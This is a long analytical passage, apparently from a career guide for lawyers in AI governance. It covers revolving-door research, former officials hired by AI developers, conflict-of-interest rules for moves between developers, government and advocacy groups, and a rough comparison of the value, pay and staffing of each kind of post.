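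Bunching is good evidence of motive because little else changes at that salary, and Kalmenovitz and colleagues found no material change in responsibilities. The SEC was exempt from the ban until 2013, and its salaries began to bunch only in 2014. The officials who bunched had earned more promotions and bonuses than others earlier in their careers, then accepted fewer as their salaries neared the threshold. They were also more likely to leave government, and those who left were more likely to go into lobbying. Bunching doesn't show that an official wants to work for a regulated company specifically, since someone who hoped to petition their old agency on behalf of an advocacy group would have the same reason to avoid the ban.

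In the most exposed agencies, Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 32% of regulators respond to the incentive and give up 5% of their potential pay. Other versions of the paper put the share at 31% and 49%, so the exact share is less certain than the general pattern.

These agencies also issued fewer rules, and the rules they issued cost companies less. According to the July 2023 draft, a typical agency in this group imposed 51% fewer paperwork regulations, which required about 2 million fewer hours of work. This evidence is weaker, because agencies differ in many ways besides their employees' job prospects. The researchers adjusted for some of these differences, including each agency's powers and expected industry pay, but they acknowledge that whatever makes officials bunch might also cause the lighter regulation. They take no position on whether lighter regulation was worse for the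 public.

The SEC provides a more direct test. When the ban took effect there in 2014, it reduced the outside job prospects of lawyers paid above the salary line. Those lawyers then enforced more, which suggests that the hope of an outside job had been holding them back. If they had been enforcing hard to impress employers, the ban would have given them less reason to do so.

Making the ban longer would probably do little. The researchers modelled how officials choose jobs and estimated the effects of a two-year ban. Leniency would fall by only 0.5% to 2.7%, depending on the version of the paper, because many officials would keep their salaries below the level at which the ban applies. Recruitment to government would fall by around 0.13%. In the model, doubling the chance of catching and reprimanding lenient officials would halve leniency but reduce recruitment by 4.1%.

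### Patents, banks and the top of the SEC

Patent examiners are the clearest case of officials favouring future employers. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) found that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. A high opinion of one firm's applications would not explain leniency towards other possible employers. The agency also issued lower-quality patents, as measured by how often later patents cited them.

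Research on finance is more favourable to the revolving door. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster found that financial firms took less risk soon after hiring former regulators. This suggests that the firms wanted people who understood risk and could help them comply, though a firm might also hire a former regulator because it had already decided to be more careful. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which lenient bank regulators had trouble finding private jobs.

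In *Revolving Elites* (2019), James Cox and Randall Thomas traced the careers of the directors who run the SEC's main divisions. They worried about directors who arrive from private practice and later return to it. Such a director could favor industry without being offered a deal, because someone who has spent fifteen years defending banks may sincerely find the banks' arguments more convincing. A director's view of which cases deserve attention also affects everyone who works under them.

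In *The Non-Revolving Door* (2021), Alexander Platt found a pattern that most of this research had missed: lawyers leaving the SEC rarely join plaintiffs' firms, which sue companies on behalf of investors. Those firms would value a reputation for toughness and would have no corporate clients to offend. If they hired from the SEC as often as defence firms do, its lawyers would have more to gain from being tough. That they rarely do is a reason to doubt that the market for SEC lawyers rewards only skill.

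### Why the findings differ

Much of the difference probably comes from whether outsiders can see the official's work. An SEC trial lawyer's name appears on the court docket, and the opposing defence firm can judge how well that lawyer prepares a case. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that hardly anyone reviews, and each generous one directly benefits a particular applicant. When an official leaves a rule unwritten, outsiders may have no evidence of it.

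The effect of a future job also depends on the employer. A firm that defends companies against the SEC gets more work when the SEC sues more often, so it has no reason to want an agency that rarely sues, even if it wants leniency for its own clients. A regulated company, by contrast, would rather have fewer rules and fewer lawsuits. *How Firms, Bureaucrats, and Ministries Benefit from the Revolving Door* (2026) reports that in Japan, senior officials from the elite economic ministries are the most likely to join for-profit companies, and that they bring those companies measurable benefits. Eckstein and colleagues examined 6,430 directors and executives of large American companies and found that moves from government vary by agency, seniority and industry. They argue that the rules on such moves should vary too.

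The two SEC findings can both be true, because lawyers who hope to leave may open fewer cases and still fight hard in the ones that go ahead. The studies also cover different people and periods. The trial cases date from 1990 to 2007, and the ban affected only well-paid lawyers, starting in 2014.

For AI enforcement, this makes a public lawsuit the least worrying kind of work. A lawyer on California's case against OpenAI has a strong reason to do it well, because law firms that might hire them will be watching. The prospect of an industry job could more easily influence how a lawyer sorts incident reports under SB 53. A state lawyer can accept a developer's argument that a break-in wasn't reportable and close the file, and an advocate would probably never learn about it because the reports aren't public. Rule-writing falls in between, because drafts become public but weak wording can be hard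 to recognise as a favour.

AI lawyers also have far fewer possible employers than SEC lawyers. deHaan and colleagues counted 398 law firms that defended SEC cases in 2003 alone. There are only a few developers, so an enforcement lawyer who hopes for an in-house job will often be investigating a company that could offer one. Law firms that defend developers are also possible employers, and they will want people who know how to run an investigation. Advocacy groups could in principle be the tough-minded employers that Platt found missing, but they have few jobs and pay much less.

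Giving regulators new powers may make industry jobs more tempting. After Congress told 25 federal agencies to write 451 financial rules in 2010, bunching rose by 6 to 10 percentage points at the affected agencies, according to Kalmenovitz and colleagues. People who had helped write the rules presumably became more valuable to companies that had to follow them. The staff of New York's RAISE Act office will soon have similar knowledge to offer companies.

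Caring about safety offers some protection, but it can also create a bias. A lawyer who thinks one developer is more responsible than the others, and hopes to work there, may give that company the benefit of the doubt. No study has measured this. A state office could guard against both problems by requiring written reasons for closing a file and having a second lawyer review them. This would be closer to the monitoring in the economists' model than to a longer ban, and it might deter fewer applicants.

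### Officials who have joined developers

Dean Ball is the best-known former official to join a developer in 2026. He advised the White House on AI from April to August 2025 and was the main author of its AI Action Plan, which called for deregulation and opposed state AI laws. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that he would lead a new team, Strategic Futures. He started in July and reports to Jason Kwon (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). The team works on OpenAI's internal governance and its proposals for legislation.

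In August, Anthropic hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, to lead its policy work and government relationships worldwide. He had co-led California's Frontier AI Working Group, whose advice led to SB 53. He had also been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, since January, and he left that post to take the job.

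Elizabeth Kelly came closest to overseeing developers. She was the founding director of the US AI Safety Institute and now heads Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia, a nonprofit that runs international policy meetings. The institute tested models by agreement with their developers and could not punish anyone. In September 2026 OpenAI also hired three people, including Jessica Schumer, to work on state policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026).

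| Person | Earlier public role | Job at a developer | Lawyer or regulator in that public role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball | White House adviser on AI | Head of Strategic Futures, OpenAI | Neither; wrote policy |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | State supreme court justice; co-leader of California's AI panel | Chief global affairs officer, Anthropic | Judge; advised on AI law but did not enforce it |
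| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US AI Safety Institute | Head of Beneficial Deployments, Anthropic | Ran a testing body without enforcement powers |
| Jessica Schumer | Chief of staff, Council of Economic Advisers | North-eastern policy and partnerships, OpenAI | Neither; an economic policy post |

None of the four had prosecuted a developer or decided whether to fine one, so their moves provide little evidence about whether AI enforcement lawyers will become lenient. They do show that developers want people who understand governments and know the people in them.

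The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group opposed to corporate influence on government, objects to AI companies hiring former officials. By 3 August 2026, its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior Biden officials who had gone to AI companies. The group worries particularly about people who may return to power under a future Democratic president. In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, Dardari (2026) calls the revolving door one of the industry's tools for getting what it wants, "from lax regulations to lucrative contracts."

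The tracker is a useful list of officials, but it can't show that any of them did the industry a favour. It includes people who went to chipmakers, consultancies and venture capital firms as well as developers. It doesn't compare these officials with colleagues who went into other industries, or examine what they decided while in office. The Revolving Door Project accepts that the Trump administration's attacks on the civil service may have pushed out some officials who wanted to stay, but argues that they could have found jobs outside AI, or at least jobs that don't involve relations with government.

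Ball's case can be explained without a secret bargain, because a company can simply hire someone who already agrees with it. The Revolving Door Project notes that he strongly opposed SB 1047, California's vetoed safety bill, and has repeatedly supported overriding state AI laws. OpenAI also opposed the bill and lobbies for federal law to override the states. Such hiring could still influence other officials, because an ambitious adviser can see which opinions lead to a good job.

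Supporters of such hires say that companies make better decisions when they employ people who understand government. Ball told Axios that he saw a chance to shape a new kind of institution. Kwon said that he and Ball wouldn't always agree, and that OpenAI would be better for having Ball test its thinking. Shive and Forster's results give this argument some support. But they studied financial firms, where former regulators could help manage familiar risks, while Ball and Cuéllar took jobs mostly in policy and government relations. A former regulator who ran a developer's incident reporting would be a closer parallel to the hires they studied.

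Connections don't guarantee lenient treatment either. Varnham O'Regan, in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*, listed Anthropic's hiring of Biden-era Democrats among the signs that it wasn't trying to please the new administration. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's export order took two of Anthropic's models offline. That year, Anthropic had appointed at least two former Trump officials by October, one of them to its board, and OpenAI had hired at least three, according to Eastmoney's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026). Both companies evidently think it matters which party their recruits have connections in.

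### People who move from industry into government

Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers, and now directs the Trump administration's AI policy, according to the Revolving Door Project (2026). The main worry about officials like him is that they may bring the industry's assumptions with them, whether or not they plan to go back to industry.

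Some links between officials and industry are much weaker. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes how Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan while he worked in the Biden administration, and the federal government reimbursed the university. He had come from a Georgetown research centre that got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was a major early investor in Anthropic. Such a connection is reasonable to disclose, but it is weak evidence that Buchanan favoured Anthropic.

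There is little research on officials who came from industry. deHaan and colleagues also compared SEC lawyers from private law firms with other SEC lawyers and found no systematic difference in how their cases ended, but they had earlier career histories for only part of their sample. Two studies from 1979 and 1986 found that members of the Federal Communications Commission with industry experience were more sympathetic to industry. Later researchers pointed out that the commissioners' party loyalties might explain this.

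A former in-house lawyer could be one of the most useful people for a state AI unit to hire. Someone who has prepared a developer's incident reports would know to ask for the events that the company considered and decided not to report. The lawyer would have to rely on general experience rather than the former client's secrets. The unit should also ask whether the lawyer still owns shares in the company, since a large fine or a delayed release could then cost them money.

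## How one job limits the next: conflict-of-interest rules

A state AI unit could learn a lot from a developer's former lawyer, but conflict-of-interest rules would keep that lawyer off some of the cases they know best. The rules restrict every move between developers, regulators and advocates, some much more than others. A lawyer who expects to hold more than one of these jobs should think about the order before taking the first.

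### The conduct rules over a career

Under Rule 1.7 of the Model Rules, a lawyer may not act directly against a current client, even in an unrelated case. A conflict also exists if the lawyer's other duties or own interests create a significant risk of weakening the representation. Clients can usually consent to either conflict in writing, provided the lawyer reasonably believes he or she can still represent them well.

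Money is the most obvious personal interest. If an advocate still owns $400,000 of shares from an earlier job at a developer and now represents a family suing that company, a verdict that cut the share price by 5% would cost the advocate $20,000. The advocate could explain this to the family and ask for their written consent, but selling the shares would be simpler. Strong beliefs can also cause a conflict. In-house counsel who mainly want to slow the company down should ask whether they can represent it properly.

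Rule 1.9 applies after the work for a client ends. The New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.9. Duties to Former Clients* bars a lawyer from acting against a former client's interests in "the same or a substantially related matter" without that client's written consent. California has the same standard, according to the Bar Association of San Francisco's *Risk management duties owed to former clients under the new rules*, and treats two cases as related if taking the second would create a substantial risk that the lawyer would undo the earlier work or use the former client's secrets against it. In an example from the official comment, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, a lawyer who drafted a contract for one client can't try to rescind it for another. A lawyer who wrote a developer's safety framework would probably face the same objection if they later attacked its wording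 in court.

The duty of confidentiality never expires, but a lawyer may *use* a former client's information in later work if this doesn't disadvantage that client or if the information has become "generally known", according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers’ Duty of Confidentiality, Part V*. The ABA interprets "generally known" narrowly, so a fact in a court file that few people have opened probably doesn't qualify.

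Rule 1.10 extends one lawyer's conflict to everyone in the same firm (imputed disqualification). A company's legal department and a nonprofit's legal staff both count as firms. If the conflict comes from a new hire's previous job, the Model Rules let colleagues continue with the case as long as they notify the former client and screen the new hire from the matter and its fees. California allows this only if the new hire did not substantially participate in the earlier matter. A three-lawyer nonprofit in San Francisco that hired the lawyer who wrote a developer's safety framework might therefore lose the ability to sue over that framework.

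Rule 1.11 covers moves into and out of government. According to the official comment in the American Bar Association's *Client-Lawyer Relationship*, former government lawyers may not work on a matter in which they participated "personally and substantially" as officials unless the agency consents, even if they would stay on the same side. For example, a lawyer who sued a developer for California couldn't bring the same claim for a private client without the state's permission. Otherwise, officials might use public powers to build a case they planned to profit from later.

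The new firm can still take the case if it screens the lawyer and promptly notifies the agency. The screened lawyer can draw an ordinary salary but can't share in the fee from that case. When a lawyer enters government, the personal conflict remains but doesn't extend to colleagues, though the American Bar Association considers it prudent to screen the lawyer.

For former officials, a "matter" means something that involves specific parties, such as an investigation or a lawsuit. It doesn't ordinarily include writing a general rule. The ABA chose this limit because a wider ban would discourage good lawyers from entering public service.

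The District of Columbia is stricter about individual cases. Its version of the rule, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*, lets an agency waive a lawyer's personal bar only if the lawyer is moving to another government body. The bar also covers substantially related matters. If a reasonable person could infer that the lawyer may have had access to useful information, the lawyer has to prove otherwise. To screen the lawyer, the new firm must send the agency signed statements from the lawyer and a colleague.

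Rule 1.11 also protects companies that the government has investigated. A state lawyer who has read a developer's confidential incident logs under a subpoena may not later represent a private client against the developer if using those logs could materially harm the developer. This restriction covers only information the lawyer actually knows. *American Bar Association issues new ethics guidance for public lawyers* (Dino, 2024) reports that the ABA issued a formal opinion in 2024 on disqualifying current and former government lawyers.

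Under Rule 5.6, an employer can't make its lawyers promise never to work for a competitor or represent its critics after they leave. Whether the rule also bars financial penalties for leaving is less clear. In *Cohen v. Lord, Day & Lord* (1989), New York's highest court refused to enforce an agreement that let a law firm withhold money from a partner who left to compete with it. In-house counsel could make a similar argument if a developer threatened to take back their vested shares for joining an advocacy group. But Rule 1.9 would still apply, so they could join the group and still be unable to take some of its cases.

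### Contacts with a former federal agency

Federal officials, whether or not they are lawyers, are also subject to a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 207 (*Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*). It sets three main limits on contacting the government on someone else's behalf to influence it.

- The ban is permanent for a matter with specific parties in which the official participated personally and substantially. It covers contact with any federal agency or court.
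- It lasts two years for a matter with specific parties that was pending under the official's responsibility during their last year, even if they never worked on it.
- Senior officials also face the one-year ban that Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied, which covers requests to their old department on any subject. Cabinet members and a few others face a wider two-year ban.

The one-year ban doesn't apply to state employees speaking for their state or university employees speaking for their university, but it has no exemption for ordinary advocacy nonprofits. It also lets a former official make an unpaid statement based on their own special knowledge. All three limits allow testimony under oath, but someone under the permanent ban needs a court order to serve as an expert witness in the matter they handled, unless they testify for the United States.

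Section 207 restricts former officials' contacts with the government but, with narrow exceptions for trade talks and foreign governments, not the advice they give. An economist who worked on the Commerce Department's June 2026 directive to Anthropic could join the company and advise its executives on how to respond. A lawyer who had worked on the directive couldn't give that advice, because Rule 1.11 forbids former government lawyers from helping a client with the same matter, even behind the scenes.

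### Shares, job offers and waivers

Another criminal statute, *18 USC 208*, applies while officials are still in office. It bars them from participating personally and substantially in a matter that affects their own financial interests or those of a spouse, a minor child, or any employer with which they are negotiating about a job. A federal lawyer must therefore stop working on a developer's case once the two begin serious job talks.

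The statute covers cases against a named company and, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024), general measures that focus on a small, identifiable class. A rule for the few companies that train frontier models would very probably be covered, even though writing it wouldn't count as a "matter" when the same lawyer later changed jobs.

An official who holds a developer's shares must stay off any matter that would directly and predictably affect the company, even if it wouldn't move the share price. Small holdings are exempt, but only if the shares are publicly traded, so even one share in an unlisted developer would keep an official off its cases. Anthropic went public in November 2026, in a record offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI hoped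 to go public that autumn, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces IPO Challenges Even After Court Victory Over Musk* (2026).

Suppose a lawyer leaves Anthropic for the Commerce Department with $10,000 in company shares and $300,000 in options. The shares alone might qualify for the exemption, which has long been capped at $15,000 for matters that name the company. The options never qualify, because the Office of Government Ethics doesn't treat them as securities for this purpose. The lawyer would have to dispose of them, stay out of every matter affecting Anthropic, or get a waiver. Staying out would also prevent the lawyer from working on rules for frontier developers, which may be why they took the job.

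To grant a waiver, the official who appointed the lawyer must decide in writing, before the work begins, that the interest isn't large enough to affect the lawyer's integrity. *The Erosion of Agency Ethics Programs* (Dylus-Yukins and Payne, 2026) reports that agencies granted 249 waivers from the criminal ethics statutes in 2025, up from a yearly average of 120 from 2021 to 2024. Agencies also referred 141 possible criminal ethics violations to the Justice Department in 2025, which declined to prosecute 94% of them.

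Those figures don't show that officials with AI shares escaped punishment, because more than half the referrals came from the Treasury and prosecutors can decline a case when the evidence is weak. But the executive branch lost 274 full-time ethics officials, so a new recruit may wait longer for advice. Senior officials must report their holdings publicly, and ethics staff review the reports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch*. In 2025, officials did not file 418 of these public reports, up from 110 the year before.

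State lawyers have separate rules. California's conflict law can disqualify an official who has as little as $2,000 invested in a company. A developer's former lawyer would be wise to sell their entire stake in the developer before joining the state's AI unit.

### Ethics pledges and limits outside Washington

Recent presidents have added ethics pledges to these statutes, but none appears to be in force now. Joe Biden's pledge barred political appointees for two years from working on specific matters involving a recent employer or client, according to the Department of the Interior's *Summary of Ethics Pledge for Political Appointees Executive Order No. 13989*. Headley (2026) reported in *Moving away from his promise, Trump lets “revolving door” restrictions lapse* that President Trump had revoked it and had not replaced it by February 2026. There is no sign of a new pledge since. Trump's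 first-term pledge included a five-year lobbying ban, which he also ended as he left office in 2021.

A developer's lawyer who becomes a federal appointee must still follow the government's ordinary impartiality rule. For one year, the rule generally keeps new officials out of specific matters involving a former employer, but the agency can make exceptions.

The rules differ considerably between California and New York, the two states with specialist AI teams. For a year after leaving office, many California officials may not take payment to lobby their old agency. New York's ban lasts two years and also covers paid work behind the scenes on matters before the agency. A lawyer who left New York's RAISE Act office for a developer couldn't prepare the company's filings to that office for two years.

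Staff who leave the EU AI Office must tell the European Commission about any new job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to work they did in their last three years there and could conflict with the Commission's interests, the Commission can forbid the move or attach conditions. For 12 months after leaving, senior officials normally may not lobby their former colleagues on subjects they handled.

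Lawyers at the UK's AI Security Institute are civil servants. For one or two years after leaving, depending on their grade, they may need approval to take an outside job. Their department can delay the move or ban them from lobbying. These rules are not statutory, so they rely mainly on employment contracts and the threat of bad publicity. English solicitors also have a different test for acting against a former client, which depends mainly on whether they hold confidential information that matters to the new case.

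### From a developer to an advocacy group

Suppose a lawyer spends three years at a large developer in San Francisco. They draft its safety framework, advise on the release of one model, and handle the aftermath when that model breaks into another company's servers. They then join a three-lawyer nonprofit that sues AI companies. Unless the developer consents, they can't:

- represent anyone against the developer over the release or the break-in;
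- represent a researcher who says the developer fired them for reporting the break-in;
- ask a court to find that the original framework was misleading, in all likelihood;
- tell colleagues, journalists or legislators about unpublished test results.

A lawsuit over the developer's *next* model is less clear. Under a comment to Rule 1.9, general knowledge of how an organisation works ordinarily doesn't disqualify its former lawyer, but knowledge of specific facts relevant to the new case does. A lawyer who knows only that the company rushes its tests might be able to take the case, but probably not if they remember executives agreeing to skip the same test for every future model. The risk of a conflict will fall over time as some of what the lawyer knows becomes obsolete.

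Lawyers who leave a developer for a nonprofit can sue other developers and use public information to draft bills. They could also defend a state law in an amicus brief, though if their old employer is the one challenging the law, the case might be too closely related to their earlier work. For the nonprofit, the imputed conflict may be the biggest problem. If California's rule did not allow screening, hiring one well-informed lawyer would stop the nonprofit's other two lawyers from bringing the cases that made it want to hire the newcomer.

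### From government to a developer

Suppose instead that the same lawyer had started as a senior official at the Commerce Department. They worked on a directive restricting one developer's model. In their last year, they were also responsible for an investigation of that developer, though they never handled it themselves. They also helped write a general standard for issuing such directives. When they join that developer's legal department, the rules restrict them in four areas.

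- **The directive.** They can't help the developer with it unless the department consents, and section 207 bans them from contacting any federal agency or court about it for good.
- **The investigation.** They can't contact federal officials or courts about it for two years, but can probably advise colleagues in private.
- **Other Commerce business.** They can't ask the department for anything on the company's behalf for one year.
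- **Disputes with rivals.** They can't represent the developer against a competitor if confidential information they learned in government could materially harm that competitor.

Former officials who helped write a general standard can advise a developer on it from their first day there. The conflict rules therefore do little to stop an official from weakening such a standard in the hope of a job.

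The move also does little to limit the developer. Its other lawyers can still fight the directive if they screen the newcomer from the matter and notify the Commerce Department. This is much easier for a company with dozens of lawyers than for a nonprofit with three.

### All six moves

These are the usual results under the Model Rules and federal law. State rules can be stricter, and the limits on revealing secrets apply to every job change.

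| Move | What the lawyer usually can't do | Effect on new colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to government | Act against the old employer in the same or a related matter without its consent; handle matters affecting it while holding a disqualifying stake | None, though screening is prudent |
| Developer to advocate | Act against the old employer in the same or a related matter without its consent | Same bar, unless screening is allowed |
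| Government to developer | Work on a specific case handled in office without the agency's consent; contact former federal colleagues during the relevant ban | May continue with screening and notice |
| Government to advocate | Bring a case they handled for the government without its consent; use confidential government information against a company | May continue with screening and notice |
| Advocate to developer | Defend the company against a former client, or in a related matter, without that client's consent | Same bar, unless screening is allowed |
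| Advocate to government | Pursue a case they brought for a private client without the agency's consent | None, though screening is prudent |

If conflicts are the only concern, a lawyer who starts in government keeps more options than one who starts at a developer. The former government lawyer has to give up particular cases, most of which will end within a few years, whereas the developer's former lawyer is shut out of many possible cases against one of the few companies that matter most. A developer's former lawyer who wants to use their inside knowledge is usually better off moving to a state office than to a small advocacy group, because their conflict won't stop their new colleagues there from acting.

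### Conflicts at law firms

Lawyers at outside firms can be barred from cases because of their colleagues' clients. Under Rules 1.7 and 1.10, if one partner advises a developer on an office lease, nobody at the firm can sue that developer over a dangerous model without the necessary consents. By May 2026 OpenAI had reportedly engaged more than a dozen of the largest US firms. If each had 1,000 lawyers, more than 12,000 lawyers would be unable to sue OpenAI without those consents, although most of them would never have taken such a case.

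Developers need large firms for many kinds of work. Bloomberg Law's *Wachtell, Sullivan & Cromwell, MoFo Get AI Giants' Deal Work* names three firms for deal work alone. Specialist fields have even fewer lawyers. Joseph Gratz of Morrison Foerster, who has defended OpenAI in almost two dozen federal lawsuits, called technology copyright "a small world" in Bloomberg Tax's *AI Startups Have These Copyright Lawyers on Speed Dial*. Many of the lawyers who had thought hard about the subject before the AI boom were Gratz's former colleagues at one small firm, which Morrison Foerster acquired.

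Even so, OpenAI's opponents have found capable lawyers. The lead lawyers a federal judge chose for a group of copyright suits against the company included partners from Susman Godfrey and three other firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Picks Firms Arguing Against OpenAI in Consolidated Suit* (2025). Those cases could bring in large damages, but a nonprofit that wants an amicus brief, or a researcher with a modest claim for lost wages, has much less to offer a firm that would be giving up a rich client.

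No AI safety group appears to have said publicly that a law firm turned it away because the firm had an AI developer as a client. The Midas Project described refusals after OpenAI's subpoena, but those came from insurers. The lack of known cases isn't strong evidence that law firms never refuse, since a firm can decline without giving a reason and a small group may not bother to ask a firm it knows works for OpenAI.

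Firms also hesitate to make arguments that could hurt their other clients. The conduct rules usually let a firm argue opposite positions for different clients in different courts. A conflict exists only if there is a significant risk that the work for one client will materially limit the work for the other, for example by setting a precedent that seriously weakens the other's case. A firm defending one developer's right to keep its training data secret could face such a conflict if it supported California's disclosure law in *xAI v. Bonta*.

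Firms also turn down work for commercial reasons. In *Positional Conflicts in the Pro Bono Context* (1999), Esther Lardent described large firms avoiding free legal work that might upset paying clients, even where the ethics rules allowed it. An associate who hopes to help safety groups in their spare time should ask before joining which developers the firm represents, and whether its pro bono committee has ever approved a brief that one of its technology clients disliked.

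## How much difference one more lawyer makes in each place

A lawyer choosing among the jobs the conflict rules leave open can consider who would do each one otherwise. If a careful lawyer turns down a job at a developer, the developer hires someone else, and the public loses only the difference between the two lawyers' work. A small advocacy group may have no one else to do the work, in which case the public loses all of it.

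### A simple comparison

The value of taking a particular post can be written as:

value = L × (a − b) + C − H

L is how much someone could reduce risk, in arbitrary points, by using every opportunity the post offered. The lawyer would achieve a share *a* of L, and the person who would otherwise get the post would achieve a share *b*. C is the value of the later options the post opens up, and H is the harm the lawyer does by helping the employer.

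The numbers here are invented, and C and H are zero for now.

| Post | L | a | b | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 100 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Government | 60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| Advocacy | 30 | 0.06 | 0 (post stays empty) | 1.8 |

A lawyer could achieve the most in the developer post, but taking it would make the least difference because the next hire would do almost as well. A lawyer in the advocacy post could achieve less than a third as much, but none of it would happen without them.

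Now suppose the developer's next choice is a capable lawyer who cares little about safety and would achieve only 0.02. The developer post is then worth 100 × (0.06 − 0.02) = 4, more than twice as much as the advocacy post. But if the safety-motivated lawyer also helps the company launch products sooner, doing 3 points of harm, the value falls back to 1.

The ranking depends heavily on *b*, which is the hardest input to estimate because applicants rarely know who else has applied. If *b* at the developer is 0.04 rather than 0.05, the post is worth 2 and moves from last place to first. An error of the same size in *b* for the advocacy post would change that post's value by only 0.3. Advocacy also loses its lead if the post would not otherwise stay empty. If a second candidate would achieve 0.05 there, the post is worth only 0.3.

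The difference a new lawyer makes depends on why the post is empty. If a group has the money but can't find a lawyer, it gains everything a new recruit achieves. If it lacks the money, a willing applicant adds nothing until a donor pays the salary, and the donor might otherwise have spent that money on something nearly as useful.

L can be much lower than you would expect from the job title. In March the California Department of Justice (2026) advertised for technology lawyers to join its Consumer Protection Section, which handles AI alongside predatory lending, tenant protection and for-profit schools. If a recruit spent a fifth of their time on advanced AI, L in the government example would drop from 60 to 12, and the value from 1.2 to 0.24.

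The formula also leaves out what the runner-up does next. If a safety-minded lawyer takes the developer post and the runner-up, who cares just as much about safety, joins a state office instead, the state gains too. That is a reason not to worry much about beating another good candidate to a job.

The formula doesn't fit lobbying well, because a second person making the same argument may add to the first person's effect rather than replace it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, argues that funders mistake repetition for redundancy, when policymakers usually change their minds only after several independent people have told them the same thing. The author, who admits to a stake in the conclusion, often heard that others had "already covered" an institution, but sometimes found that this meant one talk in 2023. The argument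 is weaker for litigators, since a second amicus brief that repeats the first adds little.

### What the jobs pay

Job notices from 2026 give a rough idea of who might apply for each post. Anthropic's *Regulatory Counsel, AI Regulation, US* describes a nearly ideal job for a safety-minded lawyer at an AI developer, with responsibility for the company's published safety frameworks and incident reporting. OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance* focuses on British, European and similar rules.

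The California pay bands come from *Worker Rights & Fair Labor Attorney*, a notice on the National Association of Attorneys General website. It concerns a different section of the state's Justice Department but lists the grades for the department's lawyers generally. The federal figures are from OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026), the government's pay table for the Washington area, where experienced lawyers are usually on grade 14 or 15. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026) advertises a policy job that doesn't require a law licence, though a law degree counts as six years of experience. The only nonprofit figure is for a LawAI research fellowship listed on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, so it may be a poor guide to what litigators earn.

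| Post | Yearly salary | Experience wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic regulatory counsel | $335,000–$385,000 | 8–12 years preferred |
| OpenAI senior compliance counsel | $330,000–$366,000, plus shares | At least 10 years |
| Federal lawyer, grades 14 and 15 | $143,913–$197,200 | Varies |
| California deputy attorney general, grade IV | About $144,000–$193,000 | Substantial |
| New York RAISE Act assistant director for policy | $127,507–$160,911 | 10 years, including 3 with AI |
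| LawAI academic fellow | $130,000 | Aspiring legal scholars |

California starts people new to state employment at the bottom of the pay band, so an experienced lawyer who chose the state over Anthropic would give up at least $191,000 a year, before counting any shares. New York pays its RAISE Act policy staff less than its banking lawyers. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Deputy Counsel* (2026) offers $172,787 to $213,995 to someone with ten years' experience.

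High pay probably raises *b* at developers because it attracts strong lawyers, but it doesn't select for people who worry about catastrophe. The next hire at Anthropic may draft as well as anyone and still never ask about a missing test. In the state offices, lower pay should attract fewer experienced applicants, which would lower *b*, but it could also mean that those who do apply care more about the work, which would raise it. No public figures show how many lawyers apply for any of these posts, so the best an applicant can do is ask how long the job has been open and whether anyone has turned it down.

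New graduates mostly can't choose among the three yet, because both developers want around a decade of practice. California's lowest grade for deputy attorneys general is a more realistic first step, and it starts at about $96,000.

### How many people California has for the job

California's budget gives the best picture of government staffing. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) lists a request for eight Justice Department posts to implement SB 53, costing $2.2 million in the first year. The Office of Emergency Services asked for two, to build the systems that receive incident reports and risk summaries. The California Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approved both requests. The budget papers don't show how many of the eight posts are for lawyers.

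In the same budget, the Justice Department also asked for two deputy attorneys general, a legal secretary and money for outside consultants to pursue illegal online gambling. It expects that team to litigate one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. If AI cases need similar effort, one more lawyer means at most one more case at a time, and a complicated case like the one against OpenAI may need a bigger team. Even one more case could matter, though, because there are only a few large developers and the others would read the result closely.

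However, a good applicant fills one of the eight existing posts rather than adding a ninth, so the gain depends on who else would have filled it or how long it would have stayed vacant. In August 2026 the California Department of Justice was trying to fill "numerous attorney positions" across the state (*Current DAG Vacancies*, 2026). This is weak evidence of a shortage of AI lawyers, because the positions covered all kinds of legal work and any large office always has some vacancies.

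Money may be the tighter limit. The state pays for many consumer protection cases from a fund that collects penalties from earlier ones. It has lent $280 million from the fund to its general budget, and expects the fund's balance to fall from $216 million in mid-2025 to $1.9 million in 2026–27 and the loan to be repaid about a year later. The SB 53 posts are paid for from the general budget, so the shortfall doesn't threaten them directly. But California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, noted that the department's staffing would depend largely on whether the attorney general chose to enforce the act. Anyone leaving a secure job for one of these posts has reason to ask how long its funding lasts.

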